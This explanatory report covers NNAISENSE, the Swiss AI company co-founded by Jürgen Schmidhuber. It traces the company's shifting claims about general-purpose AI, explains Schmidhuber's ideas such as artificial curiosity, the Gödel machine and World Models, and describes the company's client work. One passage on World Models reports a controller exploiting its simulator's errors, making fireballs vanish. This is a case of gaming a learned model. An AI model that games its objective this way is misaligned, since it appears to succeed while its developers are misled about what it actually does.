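# NNAISENSE's Goal of General-Purpose AI and How Jürgen Schmidhuber Presented It

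## What was NNAISENSE, and what did it say it would build?

In September 2014 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and four former members of his laboratory founded NNAISENSE, a small artificial intelligence company in Lugano, Switzerland. In its early years the company aimed to build a general-purpose AI, meaning one system that could learn to solve almost any problem. Meanwhile, its income came from contracts with industrial and financial firms. One of those customers, the German fund manager ACATIS, bought it in October 2025, according to FounderNest's *NNAISENSE*.

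### The founders

Schmidhuber has been scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA since 1995. His best-known work is long short-term memory (LSTM), a kind of neural network that he and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. For much of the 2010s, LSTM was the dominant tool for processing language. By 2017, more than two billion Android phones used it for speech recognition and Facebook used it for more than four billion translations a day, according to *Juergen Schmidhuber*, his biography at USI, the university in Lugano where he taught.

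The same biography opens by stating that his main goal since the age of about 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself, "then retire". This line has been repeated for years, and NNAISENSE used a shorter version when it introduced him to the audience of an online event, on BigMarker's *Welcome Note* (2022). In another biography, *Jurgen Schmidhuber*, he wants to build "an optimal scientist" before retiring. The line is a joke, but it also describes a research programme, since an AI that really could improve itself would eventually leave its maker with nothing to do.

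His reason for starting a company was more mundane. Large technology firms were hiring his people away, and he wanted to keep them.

Schmidhuber's four co-founders were Faustino Gomez, who became chief executive, Jan Koutník, Jonathan Masci and Bas Steunebrink, all former IDSIA researchers. At least one of them, Steunebrink, had worked publicly on general AI before the company existed. The programme of the 2014 AGI Conference includes *Bounded Seed-AGI*, a paper he wrote with Schmidhuber, Éric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson. (A "seed" AI is a small starting program that is supposed to grow by improving itself.) So the company did not invent the idea for investors, even if it later used the idea in its marketing.

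Sources differ somewhat on Schmidhuber's own position. BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview, lists him as president since 2014. TWIML AI's *LSTMs, Plus a Deep Learning History Lesson with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a podcast page from August 2017, introduced him as chief scientist. KAUST's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, his profile at the Saudi university where he has also worked since 2021, gives both titles. The European Commission's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a more recent official biography, calls him a former president. Gomez ran the business, which matters when a statement about the company's purpose comes from a biography of Schmidhuber.

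### The basic terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and passes on a signal based on the sum. An algorithm sets the weights during training. In the most common kind of training, the network processes an example, and the algorithm compares the output with the right answer and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Networks with many layers of units between input and output are called "deep", which is where the term "deep learning" comes from.

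In a recurrent neural network, some connections form loops, so part of what the network computes at one moment becomes part of its input at the next. This gives the network a memory, which it usually needs to follow speech or steer a car, though it can sort photographs without one.

Recurrent networks also mattered to NNAISENSE because, as its first venture investor stressed in an early 2017 PR Newswire announcement, they can learn algorithms, meaning whole procedures for turning inputs into outputs. If so, a large enough recurrent network could in principle learn to do anything a computer can do, which would make it a possible basis for a general-purpose AI. But even if a network can hold a certain program, there may be no training method that can find it.

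Early recurrent networks also forgot quickly. During training the error signal has to travel back through every time step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, then after 100 steps only about 0.00003 of the signal is left, and the network has no practical way to learn that something it received 100 steps ago was important. LSTM gets around this with a memory cell, whose content can pass from one step to the next almost unchanged. In the form that later became standard, the rule for updating the cell is

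c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

Here c is the content of the cell and g is new information that could be added to it. The values f and i are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set. When f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the cell keeps its content, and the error signal doesn't fade as it passes back through earlier time steps.

Reinforcement learning, unlike training by examples and corrections, does not require someone who knows the right answer. The system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. It gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. The investor's announcement described this as learning "without a teacher". It can be slow, because the system has to succeed by chance before it can learn from success, but it suits machines that must act in the world, where often nobody can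 write down the correct move for every situation.

That leaves the goal itself. In the BCG interview Schmidhuber spoke of "general problem solvers". He wanted machines that could find their way around almost any environment, including one they knew nothing about beforehand, and could then work out how to solve nearly any problem they met there. This is close to what NNAISENSE meant by general-purpose AI. The stress is on learning: such a system need not know much at the start, so long as it can pick up whatever it turns out to need. (People now often use the same phrase for large chatbots, which is a later usage.)

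Journalists and investors tended to speak instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can learn and solve new problems across fields about as broadly as a person can. The two ideas overlap heavily, though Schmidhuber's version isn't measured against human ability. Neither term has an agreed test, so a company that names either as its goal has not said how to tell whether it has succeeded.

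### Staff, money and advisers

NNAISENSE was tiny for a company with that goal. It had 15 employees in January 2017 and 25 in 2018, and The Org's *NNAISENSE* still lists 11 to 50. Its 2016 revenue was well under 10 million euros. Schmidhuber held that research mattered more than revenue at that stage.

NNAISENSE raised its first venture capital in January 2017 from Alma Mundi Ventures, a fund that backs technology firms selling to other businesses. The round was worth between $2 million and $5 million. In Startupticker's version of the announcement, *Alma Mundi Ventures invests in AI startup Nnaisense*, the fund called NNAISENSE an "artificial general intelligence (AGI) and very deep learning start-up". But the money was to pay for engineers and researchers to meet demand from industries such as manufacturing and financial services.

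The announcement also listed technical records that it credited to the founders' work at IDSIA, so the fund was investing largely in that laboratory's reputation. One was the highway network of May 2015, which the fund described as the first deep network with more than 100 layers that researchers could train. Another was a recurrent network that learned to drive a simulated car from camera images in 2013, a year before the company existed.

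A second round followed, apparently around the end of 2018, since startup.ch lists news of a German technology group's investment under December of that year. Samsung's venture arm led the round, according to Capital Riesgo's *NNAISENSE concludes successful Series B investment round*. The venture arm of the energy company Repsol and the German firm Schott also invested, and Alma Mundi increased its stake. The investors were largely industrial companies with processes of their own to improve. Commenting on the deal, Gomez discussed the business case for industrial automation and did not mention general-purpose AI.

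Press accounts name Sepp Hochreiter, Jaan Tallinn and Marcus Hutter as advisers. The evidence is strongest for Hochreiter, whom the 2017 announcement calls an adviser to the company. Tallinn's holding company, Metaplanet, "also invested further" in the second round, so it must have invested earlier, and it would not be unusual for an early investor to give advice as well. Hutter would have been a natural choice, since he joined Schmidhuber's laboratory in 2000 and is known for a mathematical theory of general AI, but neither funding announcement mentions him.

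The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* describes Tallinn, one of the investors, as a founding engineer of Skype and a director of the AI company DeepMind. He also co-founded two organisations concerned with catastrophic risks, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. According to the announcement of the second round, he wanted AI to serve uses that "align with human values". Tallinn took powerful AI seriously enough to fund research into its dangers, but his investment doesn't show whether he expected NNAISENSE to build it.

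### How the descriptions changed

Most of the company's statements about its purpose appear in profiles on job boards and start-up directories, such as DataCareer's *NNAISENSE* and Startupticker's *Company profile*. Schmidhuber's version appears in biographies that universities and conferences publish, including ICLR's *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), written for a talk in April 2026. Few of these texts are dated, but phrases like "over the last three years", counted from 2014, give a rough date.

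| When | Who was describing it | What NNAISENSE was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The company, on its website | Marketing general-purpose AIs, as its "ultimate goal" |
| January 2017 | Its investor, in the text on Startupticker | AGI and "very deep learning" |
| 2017 | Schmidhuber's biography at USI | Building the "first practical general purpose AI" |
| About 2017 | The company, on DataCareer | "Superhuman perception and intelligent automation", and ultimately general-purpose AIs |
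| About 2018–19 | The company, in the text on Capital Riesgo | "True AI" for industrial inspection, modelling and process control |
| About 2019 | The company, in its profile on Startupticker | Neural networks for industrial inspection, modelling and control |
| 2025 | Accounts of the company at the time of its sale | AI for financial markets |
| April 2026 | Schmidhuber's biography at ICLR | Building the "first practical general purpose AI" |

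The two company profiles are the most useful pair to compare, because the later one is plainly an edited version of the earlier. The DataCareer text presents general AI as the ultimate goal and factory work as a step toward it, saying at the end that the company's industrial partnerships are meant to advance the field "toward intelligent automation and general AI". The later profile drops that link and mentions "general purpose AI" only in a list of subjects that IDSIA had worked on since the 1990s.

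The later profile also describes the founding differently, saying that NNAISENSE was formed in 2014 "in order to build" systems for industrial processes. A reader who saw only this version would conclude that this had been the company's only aim from the start. The statement has some basis, because the company did sell to industry early on, but it leaves out what the company itself had called its ultimate purpose.

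Schmidhuber's biographies did not follow suit. The phrase "first practical general purpose AI" appears at USI in 2017 and in undated biographies at CERN (*Schmidhuber, Jürgen*) and Falling Walls, a science organisation. The word "practical" matters because his group already claimed credit for founding a mathematically rigorous theory of universal AI, but a version that one could build and run was still missing.

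The phrase was out of date when ICLR used it in April 2026. ACATIS had owned the company for about six months, and Schmidhuber had written on his website on 31 March 2026 that NNAISENSE had lately become "less AGI-focused and more specialised", with a focus on asset management. Most likely, someone reused an old biography. Directories are also out of date. For example, startup.ch shows the industrial profile, which still refers to "the last five years", alongside a November 2025 news item about the sale to an asset manager. Such texts are poor evidence of what the company was doing when a reader came across them.

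Descriptions that omitted the goal did not necessarily mean the company had given it up. In August 2017, TWIML AI quoted the company's line about "superhuman perception and intelligent automation" without the part about general-purpose AIs, but the full sentence was on DataCareer at about the same time. The descriptions probably varied partly because they were for different audiences. DataCareer is a job board, and the company's profile there ends with a link to its vacancies. The chance to work on general AI is a good way to attract young researchers, while steel and glass producers want to hear about defects and downtime.

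NNAISENSE sometimes talked about general AI to customers too. According to the business promotion agency Greater Zurich Area, when the company launched Adaptive Rational Core, a control system for factories, it presented the product as the world's first solution for AGI. This makes it hard to argue that the company talked less and less about general AI as it matured.

Still, the overall direction is fairly clear, and Schmidhuber's remark of March 2026 confirms where it ended. It is harder to tell whether the company's work changed along with its descriptions. None of them gave a date, a budget or any intermediate milestones for the ultimate goal, so the company could drop the goal from its profile without cancelling any project, and could also have kept it there for years with nobody working on it.

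## Which of Schmidhuber's ideas were meant to lead to general-purpose AI?

Schmidhuber had been publishing ideas for a general problem solver for more than twenty years when he founded NNAISENSE. They covered what a system should explore when rewards are rare, and how it could rewrite its own code, use its knowledge of the world to plan, and add skills without losing old ones. Some of these ideas were backed by mathematical proofs, some were tested in experiments, and some exist only as written proposals.

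### Artificial curiosity

Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare, as when a robot earns one only for leaving a maze. Schmidhuber proposed giving the system an extra reward for learning about its surroundings, an idea he reviewed in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008).

His 1990 version used two recurrent networks. The controller chose the actions, and the world model predicted what the system would sense next from what it had sensed and done so far. The controller received a curiosity reward in proportion to the world model's error, so it sought out situations that the model predicted badly. Schmidhuber assumed that a large error meant there was something to learn.

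This assumption fails for noise. Nobody can predict the static on an untuned television, so the prediction error never falls. In 1991 Schmidhuber therefore began to reward improvements in the world model's predictions instead of its errors. Another network learned to predict how much the world model would change. Noise gave the world model wildly varying targets, but in the long run these hardly changed its weights, so the extra network could learn to expect no progress from noise.

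Schmidhuber later restated progress in terms of data compression. A model that predicts well can store data in less space, because it can use short codes for events it expects and needs long ones only for surprises. The curiosity reward is then the number of bits saved:

reward = (bits needed to encode past experience before the model improves) − (bits needed after it improves)

In a made-up example, a robot watches a blinking light and needs 1,000 bits to store what it has seen. Once its model learns part of the light's pattern, the same record takes only 940 bits, so the robot earns a reward of 60. The robot also needs 1,000 bits to record a nearby screen showing pure noise, but it earns no reward for this because learning can't shorten the record.

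With the 1990 rule, the robot would end up at the screen. As it learns the light's pattern, it makes fewer errors there and gets less reward, while the noise keeps causing as many errors as before. A robot rewarded for compression progress has no reason to stay at the screen, or at the light once it has learned the whole pattern, because it can't save any more bits at either.

A model could still remove its errors by memorising the noise. In *On Learning to Think* (2015), Schmidhuber dealt with this by also counting the bits needed to describe the model. Memorising 1,000 random bits removes the errors but makes the model about 1,000 bits bigger.

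The controller must also predict where it will make progress. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) described a world where every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box holds noise. The controller only has to learn to open the next red box, even though it has never seen what is inside.

According to Schmidhuber, his group's experiments showed that curiosity rewards can speed up the collection of ordinary rewards, but the systems tested only approximated compression progress. The case for building curiosity into a general-purpose AI also depends on his explicit assumption that a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks. This assumption seems reasonable on the whole, but a robot could use up limited time learning to compress details, such as wallpaper patterns, that don't help with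 its later tasks.

### The Gödel machine

A curious system decides what to learn about, but it uses a learning algorithm written by a person. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber designed a program that could rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that looks for rewrites. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

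The machine starts with two programs running side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms, which are formal statements that it takes as given. The axioms describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- what actions and computations cost, and which inputs count as rewards
- whatever the designer knows about the environment
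- the rules of arithmetic and probability
- the machine's starting state, including its own code
- its goal, in the form of a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life

The searcher runs small programs that generate proofs. Each program w has a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs, and in round i it may run for up to 2^i · P(w) steps. The time limits double with each round, so every program eventually gets as much time as it needs.

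Along with a proof, the searcher puts forward a particular rewrite. The machine carries out the rewrite only if it has proved a theorem of this form:

utility of switching to the new code now > utility of keeping the old code and searching on

The right-hand side, the utility of waiting, includes everything the searcher might find later. If a much better rewrite were likely to turn up next week, waiting would have a high utility and the proof would fail. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this. It states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for another one. The same test applies to the goal, which the machine can change only if it proves that the change is better by the old goal's standards.

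The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. If it finds no proof that a change would be useful, it keeps running its original software, however bad that is. Gödel's results also imply that some true statements have no proof, so the machine may be unable to make some real improvements. And if its axioms are consistent but describe the environment wrongly, the machine could prove that a harmful change is useful.

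The main practical objection is that useful proofs are too hard to find. Schmidhuber proved that his search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-generating program, but the constant is roughly 1/P(w), where P(w) is that program's probability. If there are 10 equally likely instructions, a program of 50 instructions has a probability of 10^−50, and the search needs something like 10^50 steps to reach it. At 10^18 steps per second, this would take about 3 × 10^24 years.

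Schmidhuber replied that important mathematical proofs increasingly depend on automated search, and that people face the same limits when a proof is hard to find. But people rarely demand a proof before trying an improvement to see if it works. In a 2018 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he conceded that the overhead of proof search is too large to ignore for everyday problems. This was why his group also worked on recurrent networks, which lack such a guarantee but are much more practical.

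### Testing rewrites instead of proving them

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Schmidhuber did not co-write, keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proofs with tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that proving a change to an AI system will help is impossible in practice. For instance, a new tool might help one language model and confuse another. A stronger theorem prover would not solve this problem, because nobody has axioms from which the answer would follow.

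Their system begins with a single coding agent, made up of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
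4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to existing software, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes, and also in a separate run without the archive. On SWE-bench, the best agent's line of descent included two dips in performance, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have missed that agent.

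The gains do not seem to be specific to one model. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved agent scored 59.5% and the original 19.0%. But the agents had improved only the tools and working methods around the language model, not the model itself, and they could not alter the rule for choosing parents. The system is therefore much more limited than a Gödel machine, which can revise all of its software.

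Other systems have loosened some of these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, the later Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive whole lineages of agents are. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two more systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Gödel Agent came out before the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* cites a 2012 paper by Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, who later co-founded NNAISENSE, in its account of the original Gödel machine.

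Schmidhuber's group had tested self-modifications in the 1990s. Its "success-story algorithm" undid any change that was not followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. The algorithm ran on the computers of the time, but it is theoretically much weaker than the Gödel machine, as Schmidhuber noted in 2003.

### Learning to think

In the 1990 design, the controller could plan by having the world model simulate the future one step at a time, which is laborious. Someone planning a train journey thinks about which train to catch without imagining every footstep on the way to the station.

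In *On Learning to Think*, Schmidhuber proposed that the controller should learn for itself how to use the world model, a large recurrent network that has learned to predict what the system senses. The designer freezes the model's weights and adds connections in both directions between it and the much smaller controller. Training then changes only the controller and these connections. Through them, the controller can send a pattern of activity into the model as a query and read the resulting activity as an answer. Training keeps whatever brings more reward, and nobody decides in advance what the queries should mean. The controller can also learn to ignore the model. After a trial, the model's weights are unfrozen, it trains on the new experience, and the cycle repeats.

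The argument that this could take less computation than learning from scratch comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of programs. If q is the solution to the new task and p is the world model, K(q | p) is the length of the shortest program that produces q when p is already available. Suppose the shortest solution from scratch is 40 bits long, but a program that can call on the model needs only 20. There are about a trillion 40-bit programs and only about a million 20-bit ones, so the search is far smaller. Schmidhuber gave the example of a robot learning to put toys in boxes using a model trained on videos of people doing so. Human hands differ from the robot's, but much of what the model has learned about the task should still be useful.

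For this to work, the model has to contain relevant information and the controller has to be able to extract it quickly. Schmidhuber stated both conditions but did not show that ordinary training would satisfy the second. The 2015 report contains no experiments, and Schmidhuber wrote that results would follow in separate papers. Its closest evidence comes from an earlier system that did not use neural networks, in which reusing code from previous solutions made the search for more complex ones 1,000 times faster. He took the basic ideas from a grant proposal of autumn 2014, when NNAISENSE started.

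### What *World Models* tested

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber built a simpler system along these lines and tested it on two video games. David Ha was at Google Brain, and Schmidhuber listed both NNAISENSE and IDSIA as his affiliations.

Their agent had three parts. A vision network compressed each frame of the game into a short list of numbers, z. A recurrent network predicted the next z and kept a memory, h, of what had happened. The controller used a single linear formula, a = W[z h] + b, to compute an action, a, from z and h. In the first game, the controller had 867 adjustable values, while the two networks together had nearly 4.8 million. This made the controller small enough to train with an evolutionary method, which tries many settings and builds on the best.

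The first game, a car race on randomly generated tracks, counts as solved when an agent averages 900 over 100 runs. The full agent scored 906 ± 21, compared with 838 ± 11 for the best earlier result on the public leaderboard. Without access to the recurrent network's memory, the same controller scored 632 ± 251, so the world model clearly helped.

In the second game, *Take Cover*, the player dodges fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived. This time the controller trained entirely inside the world model's simulation of the game before playing the real one. A setting called temperature controlled how random the simulation was.

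| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The best score, 1092, was well above the 750 needed to solve the game and the earlier record of 820, though it varied enormously from run to run. At low temperatures, the simulated monsters never fired, so the controller got nearly perfect scores in the simulation but did slightly worse in the real game than a random agent (210). In early experiments, it also learned to move in ways that made simulated fireballs vanish. A controller that learns inside a model will exploit the model's mistakes, and adding randomness makes this harder.

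These results support the older idea of training a controller with a predictive model. Ha and Schmidhuber acknowledge that they did not test the learned queries of 2015, since their model predicts step by step, much like the systems of 1990. They did not test curiosity either, because all the training data came from random play. For harder games, they suggested rewarding the agent where the model predicts badly. This is the 1990 rule, which can reward the agent for seeking out noise. They also mentioned rewarding improvements in compression.

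Even so, later methods inherited and modified the paper's division into vision, memory and controller, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

### One Big Net For Everything

In *One Big Net For Everything* (2018), Schmidhuber proposed merging the controller and the world model into a single recurrent network, which he called ONE. The paper appeared in February, a month before *World Models*. It addresses the well-known tendency of neural networks to forget old skills when training on a new task changes the weights that held them.

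A copy of ONE would therefore learn the new task by trial and error, and may forget other things in the process. An untrained network attempts the same task in parallel, in case the old skills hinder learning. Once either succeeds, the system stores a record of its inputs and outputs. It then retrains ONE to reproduce this behaviour along with the recorded behaviour for every older skill still worth keeping. ONE also learns from all the records, including those of failed attempts, to predict what happens next.

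Imitation is much easier than trial and error, which was feasible only for fairly small networks. With this arrangement, a large network would need trial and error only once per skill. In Schmidhuber's example, one copy learns to always go to the north-east corner of a maze and a later copy learns to always go to the north-west corner, both ignoring spoken commands. During retraining, ONE learns which command goes with which corner without entering the maze again.

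He also expected that squeezing many skills into one limited network would force related skills to share parts, which new tasks could then reuse. Of all his designs, this one fits best with the company's plan to gather skills from client projects. But the paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much such a network would forget after a hundred tasks or how much faster it would learn the next one. Schmidhuber accepted that limited retraining would not preserve everything perfectly.

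### One story for the public

When Schmidhuber spoke to a general audience, he presented these separate lines of work as one story. He told Fridman that as a boy he wanted to become a physicist, then realised he could try to build a machine that would be a much better physicist than he could ever be. Such a machine would have to improve its own learning algorithm, which was the subject of his 1987 diploma thesis. He then discussed the Gödel machine and recurrent networks, and described the history of science as a history of compression progress. Kepler found that the planets' recorded positions lie more or less on ellipses, Newton explained planets and falling objects by the same law, and Einstein accounted for the remaining deviations. The "optimal scientist" in his biography also comes from this idea, since on his theory a machine rewarded for compression progress would be doing science.

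He was frank in the interview that the universal methods were impractical and the practical ones had little theory behind them. He thought the gap might be small, though, and that "just a few little tiny twists" might be enough to close it. He offered no argument for this beyond the observation that the best methods so far take only a few lines of code. The ideas differ a lot in how far he and others had taken them:

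| Idea | Proved | Tested | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curiosity | – | Systems that approximate compression progress | Curiosity as the drive of a general-purpose AI |
| Gödel machine | Any rewrite it makes is better than waiting, given its axioms | Successors that use tests instead of proofs | A practical machine that proves its rewrites useful |
| Learning to think | – | A simpler controller and world model, on two games | A controller that learns its own queries |
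| One Big Net | – | – | The whole design |

The proof therefore applies to a machine that was impractical to run, not to the neural networks that were used in practice.

Schmidhuber returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were all talking about self-improving AI, and dated the first concrete algorithms for it to his own diploma thesis. He defines true recursive self-improvement as starting with a learning algorithm that can modify its own code in any computable way, inside a framework that keeps only useful changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets part of this definition. Its agents edit their own code, but they cannot change the algorithm that trained the language model they depend on.

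As of 2026, Schmidhuber considers self-improvement in software practical, but he says that "full" self-improvement will also require self-improving hardware in the physical world. In 2003, he presented building better hardware as only one of several things a Gödel machine might do. He imagined one with a life of 100 years spending ten of them building itself a faster computer.

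## What did the company build, and did it lead towards general-purpose AI?

In January 2017 Schmidhuber argued that NNAISENSE's work for steelmakers and fund managers could lead to general-purpose AI. He said each contract would teach the company's AI a new skill, and the skills would build up until the system could handle any problem. "We always let it learn something new on top of the previous professions," he said, according to EghtesadOnline's *AI Pioneer Wants to Build the Renaissance Machine of the Future* (2017), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The company also said it chose projects for what the machine would learn from them, not for the fee.

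NNAISENSE planned to use its small size to its advantage. It had nothing like Google's store of search data, but it could move quickly from one industry to another. Rajeev Singh-Molares, a partner at its investor Alma Mundi Ventures, thought the big companies lacked "cross-industry data" from fields such as insurance, banking and car making.

All this depended on transfer, meaning that learning one task helps a system learn another faster. Researchers can measure transfer by counting training trials. If an untrained network needs 10,000 trials to learn to control a furnace, and a network that can already park a car needs only 6,000, then learning to park has helped. If the second network needs 12,000, its earlier training has slowed it down. Some transfer between similar tasks is common, but it is less obvious how learning to park a car could help a system learn to handle company accounts.

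Gomez told Bloomberg that the company had seen encouraging early signs of transfer. He gave no figures, and Alma Mundi's announcement that month included none on transfer. He also said that NNAISENSE ultimately wanted to stop learning the solution to every problem from scratch, which suggests that it still mostly did so in 2017.

EghtesadOnline reported that some AI researchers doubted the plan. It noted that IBM and the German company Arago had applied AI to unrelated projects for years "without achieving consciousness". The comparison raises a difficulty for the plan, because a company can serve many industries without any of its systems becoming more general. But consciousness is a poor test, since NNAISENSE was not trying to build a conscious machine.

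The same story is ambiguous about whether NNAISENSE had built one system or several. It opens by describing one machine that had learned to park and was now learning to trade stocks and find flaws in steel, but later says only that NNAISENSE had applied "similar techniques" to the three jobs. A single system that had learned all three would have been a real step towards Schmidhuber's goal, while three separate networks, trained by the same people with similar methods, would be ordinary work for an AI consultancy.

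The second description is probably more accurate. In its later profile on startup.ch, NNAISENSE said it delivered "custom solutions" to its partners. *One Big Net For Everything*, which describes the untested design that fits the plan best, came out more than a year after the interview.

Client secrecy may have been another obstacle. In 2018 Schmidhuber mentioned a powerful medical technology but would not name the customer or describe the system, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget*. "We may never disclose it," he said. A customer that secretive might well object if NNAISENSE reused a network trained on its data for another client.

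### Parking, steel and running

The best-documented client project is a model car that NNAISENSE and Audi taught to park. They showed it on stage at the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2016. A recurrent network first learned to park in simulation through reinforcement learning, with only raw camera images as input. The team then moved the trained network to the model car, where it controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes. According to PR Newswire, the car could reach the parking spot from any starting position, and this was the first time reinforcement learning had been used to park a vehicle.

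Training in simulation makes sense because a system that learns by trial and error crashes a lot at first. The hard part is moving to a real car, because simulated images never look quite like real ones and a network that parks perfectly in the simulator may fail on the road. Getting it to work on a physical vehicle was an achievement, although the announcement gave no success rate. This was a sort of transfer, but it was between two versions of the same task, and the demonstration required no skill other than parking.

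The steel project involved only perception. By January 2017 a large steel producer, presumably NNAISENSE's client ArcelorMittal, was testing networks that detected defects and classified materials. The announcement gave no error rates. If the networks worked from camera images, the project would have been a good place to look for transfer, since a network that has learned to pick out edges and textures in one set of images can often do the same in another. But a system that labels steel, unlike the parking system, doesn't have to decide what to do next.

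NNAISENSE's clearest measured result was its win in Learning to Run, a contest held at NIPS in 2017. Each team's program had to make a simulated human body run as fast as possible along an obstacle course by continuously setting how strongly to activate each of the body's 18 muscles. NNAISENSE's runner reached 4.6 metres per second, about 10% faster than a Chinese team's 4.2. NNAISENSE beat 441 other contestants and won a computer worth $70,000, according to Bloomberg Businessweek.

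"It was important to show what we could do," said Jan Koutník, one of the founders. The win showed that a company of about 25 people could compete with much larger groups at reinforcement learning. But the contest rewarded speed in one simulated body on one kind of course. This encouraged teams to specialise, and a system that ran better was not necessarily closer to learning a different task.

NNAISENSE worked on other physical machines too. At the Hannover industrial fair in 2019, it took part in a demonstration of learning to manipulate objects with a soft robotic hand, together with Festo, a German automation company. It also had clients in 3D printing and renewable energy.

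### The product that NNAISENSE called AGI

In its marketing, the company connected only one product to its goal of general-purpose AI, the factory control system Adaptive Rational Core (ARC). Factories often have to stop production when they change what they make, and experts must then supervise the retuning of the machines. ARC was supposed to learn step by step how to reconfigure and manage a whole plant, which would save much of that time and expense.

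At its launch, ARC was described as the first solution for AGI. Bas Steunebrink, the company's Director of Artificial General Intelligence, made a much more cautious claim. According to Greater Zurich Area, he said ARC marked a move away from narrow AI "towards applied AGI and Industry 5.0". A system can be broader than the usual factory software, and so a step towards AGI, but still be useless outside a factory.

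To support even Steunebrink's version, the company would have had to show that ARC could take over an unfamiliar plant with little help, and preferably that experience in one plant made it faster in the next. The launch coverage describes no such test. It is also a weak guide to how ARC worked, because it equates LSTM, a type of neural network, with developmental robotics, the study of how robots can acquire skills in stages as children do.

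### Methods with wider uses

NNAISENSE's research was more general than its contracts. In 2019 Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, and Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues at the company tested it in a companion paper. Many reinforcement learning systems learn to predict how much reward each action will bring, then choose the action with the highest prediction. In the upside-down version, the network receives its current observation and a command specifying the desired reward, such as "earn 100 points in the next 50 steps", and outputs an action.

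This allows the system to learn from everything it does, including its failures. Suppose it tries for 100 points in 50 steps and earns only 30. The algorithm stores its actions as a correct example of how to earn 30 points in 50 steps. It trains the network on many such examples, then sets targets slightly above the network's best results so far. This turns reinforcement learning into a series of ordinary training problems with right answers. On some tasks, the method matched or beat older algorithms. Srivastava and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task, so their experiments showed that the method was widely applicable but did not test whether one agent could learn many skills.

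In 2022, NNAISENSE released EvoTorch, a free software library for evolutionary algorithms like the one that trained the controller in *World Models*. EvoTorch can score many candidate solutions at once on graphics chips, which makes searches much faster. It is a general tool in that people can use it for many kinds of problems, such as designing a wing or training a robot controller, but they have to state each problem and supply the scoring rule.

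Bayesian Flow Networks, which Alex Graves, Srivastava, Timothy Atkinson and Gomez introduced in 2023, mattered more for the company's future. Graves is a former DeepMind researcher who had earlier been Schmidhuber's doctoral student. Their method generates new data, such as images or text, by starting with a vague guess and gradually sharpening it. For continuous data such as the brightness of a pixel, the method keeps a guess μ and a precision ρ, which measures how certain the guess is. When a noisy observation y arrives with precision α, the update is

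new ρ = ρ + α

new μ = (ρμ + αy) / (ρ + α)

For example, if the guess is 0 with precision 1, and the observation is 0.8 with precision 3, the new guess is 0.6 with precision 4. The formula treats each pixel separately, so a neural network then combines all the guesses to predict the likely whole image. In training, the noisy observations come from real data. To generate a new image, the system takes them from the network's own predictions and repeats the cycle until the image is sharp.

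The method also has versions for discrete data, such as letters. Graves and colleagues reported that it was competitive on two standard image datasets and beat all the discrete diffusion models they knew of at predicting text character by character. (Diffusion models also generate data by removing noise in steps.) One mathematical framework therefore covers quite different kinds of data, which is useful. But a network still has to be trained for each dataset, and generating plausible data is only part of what a general problem solver would need to do.

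### From Quantenstein to the sale

One of NNAISENSE's early projects was Quantenstein, an AI program for choosing investments. By March 2017 NNAISENSE and ACATIS had spent almost two years developing it and were about to launch a hedge fund that would use it, as Gravrand (2017) reported in *Swiss start-up and German fund manager to launch AI hedge fund*. Co-founder Jonathan Masci called Quantenstein a completely automated portfolio manager. The training he described was conventional, with share prices and other information about companies as inputs and whatever the system was supposed to predict as outputs.

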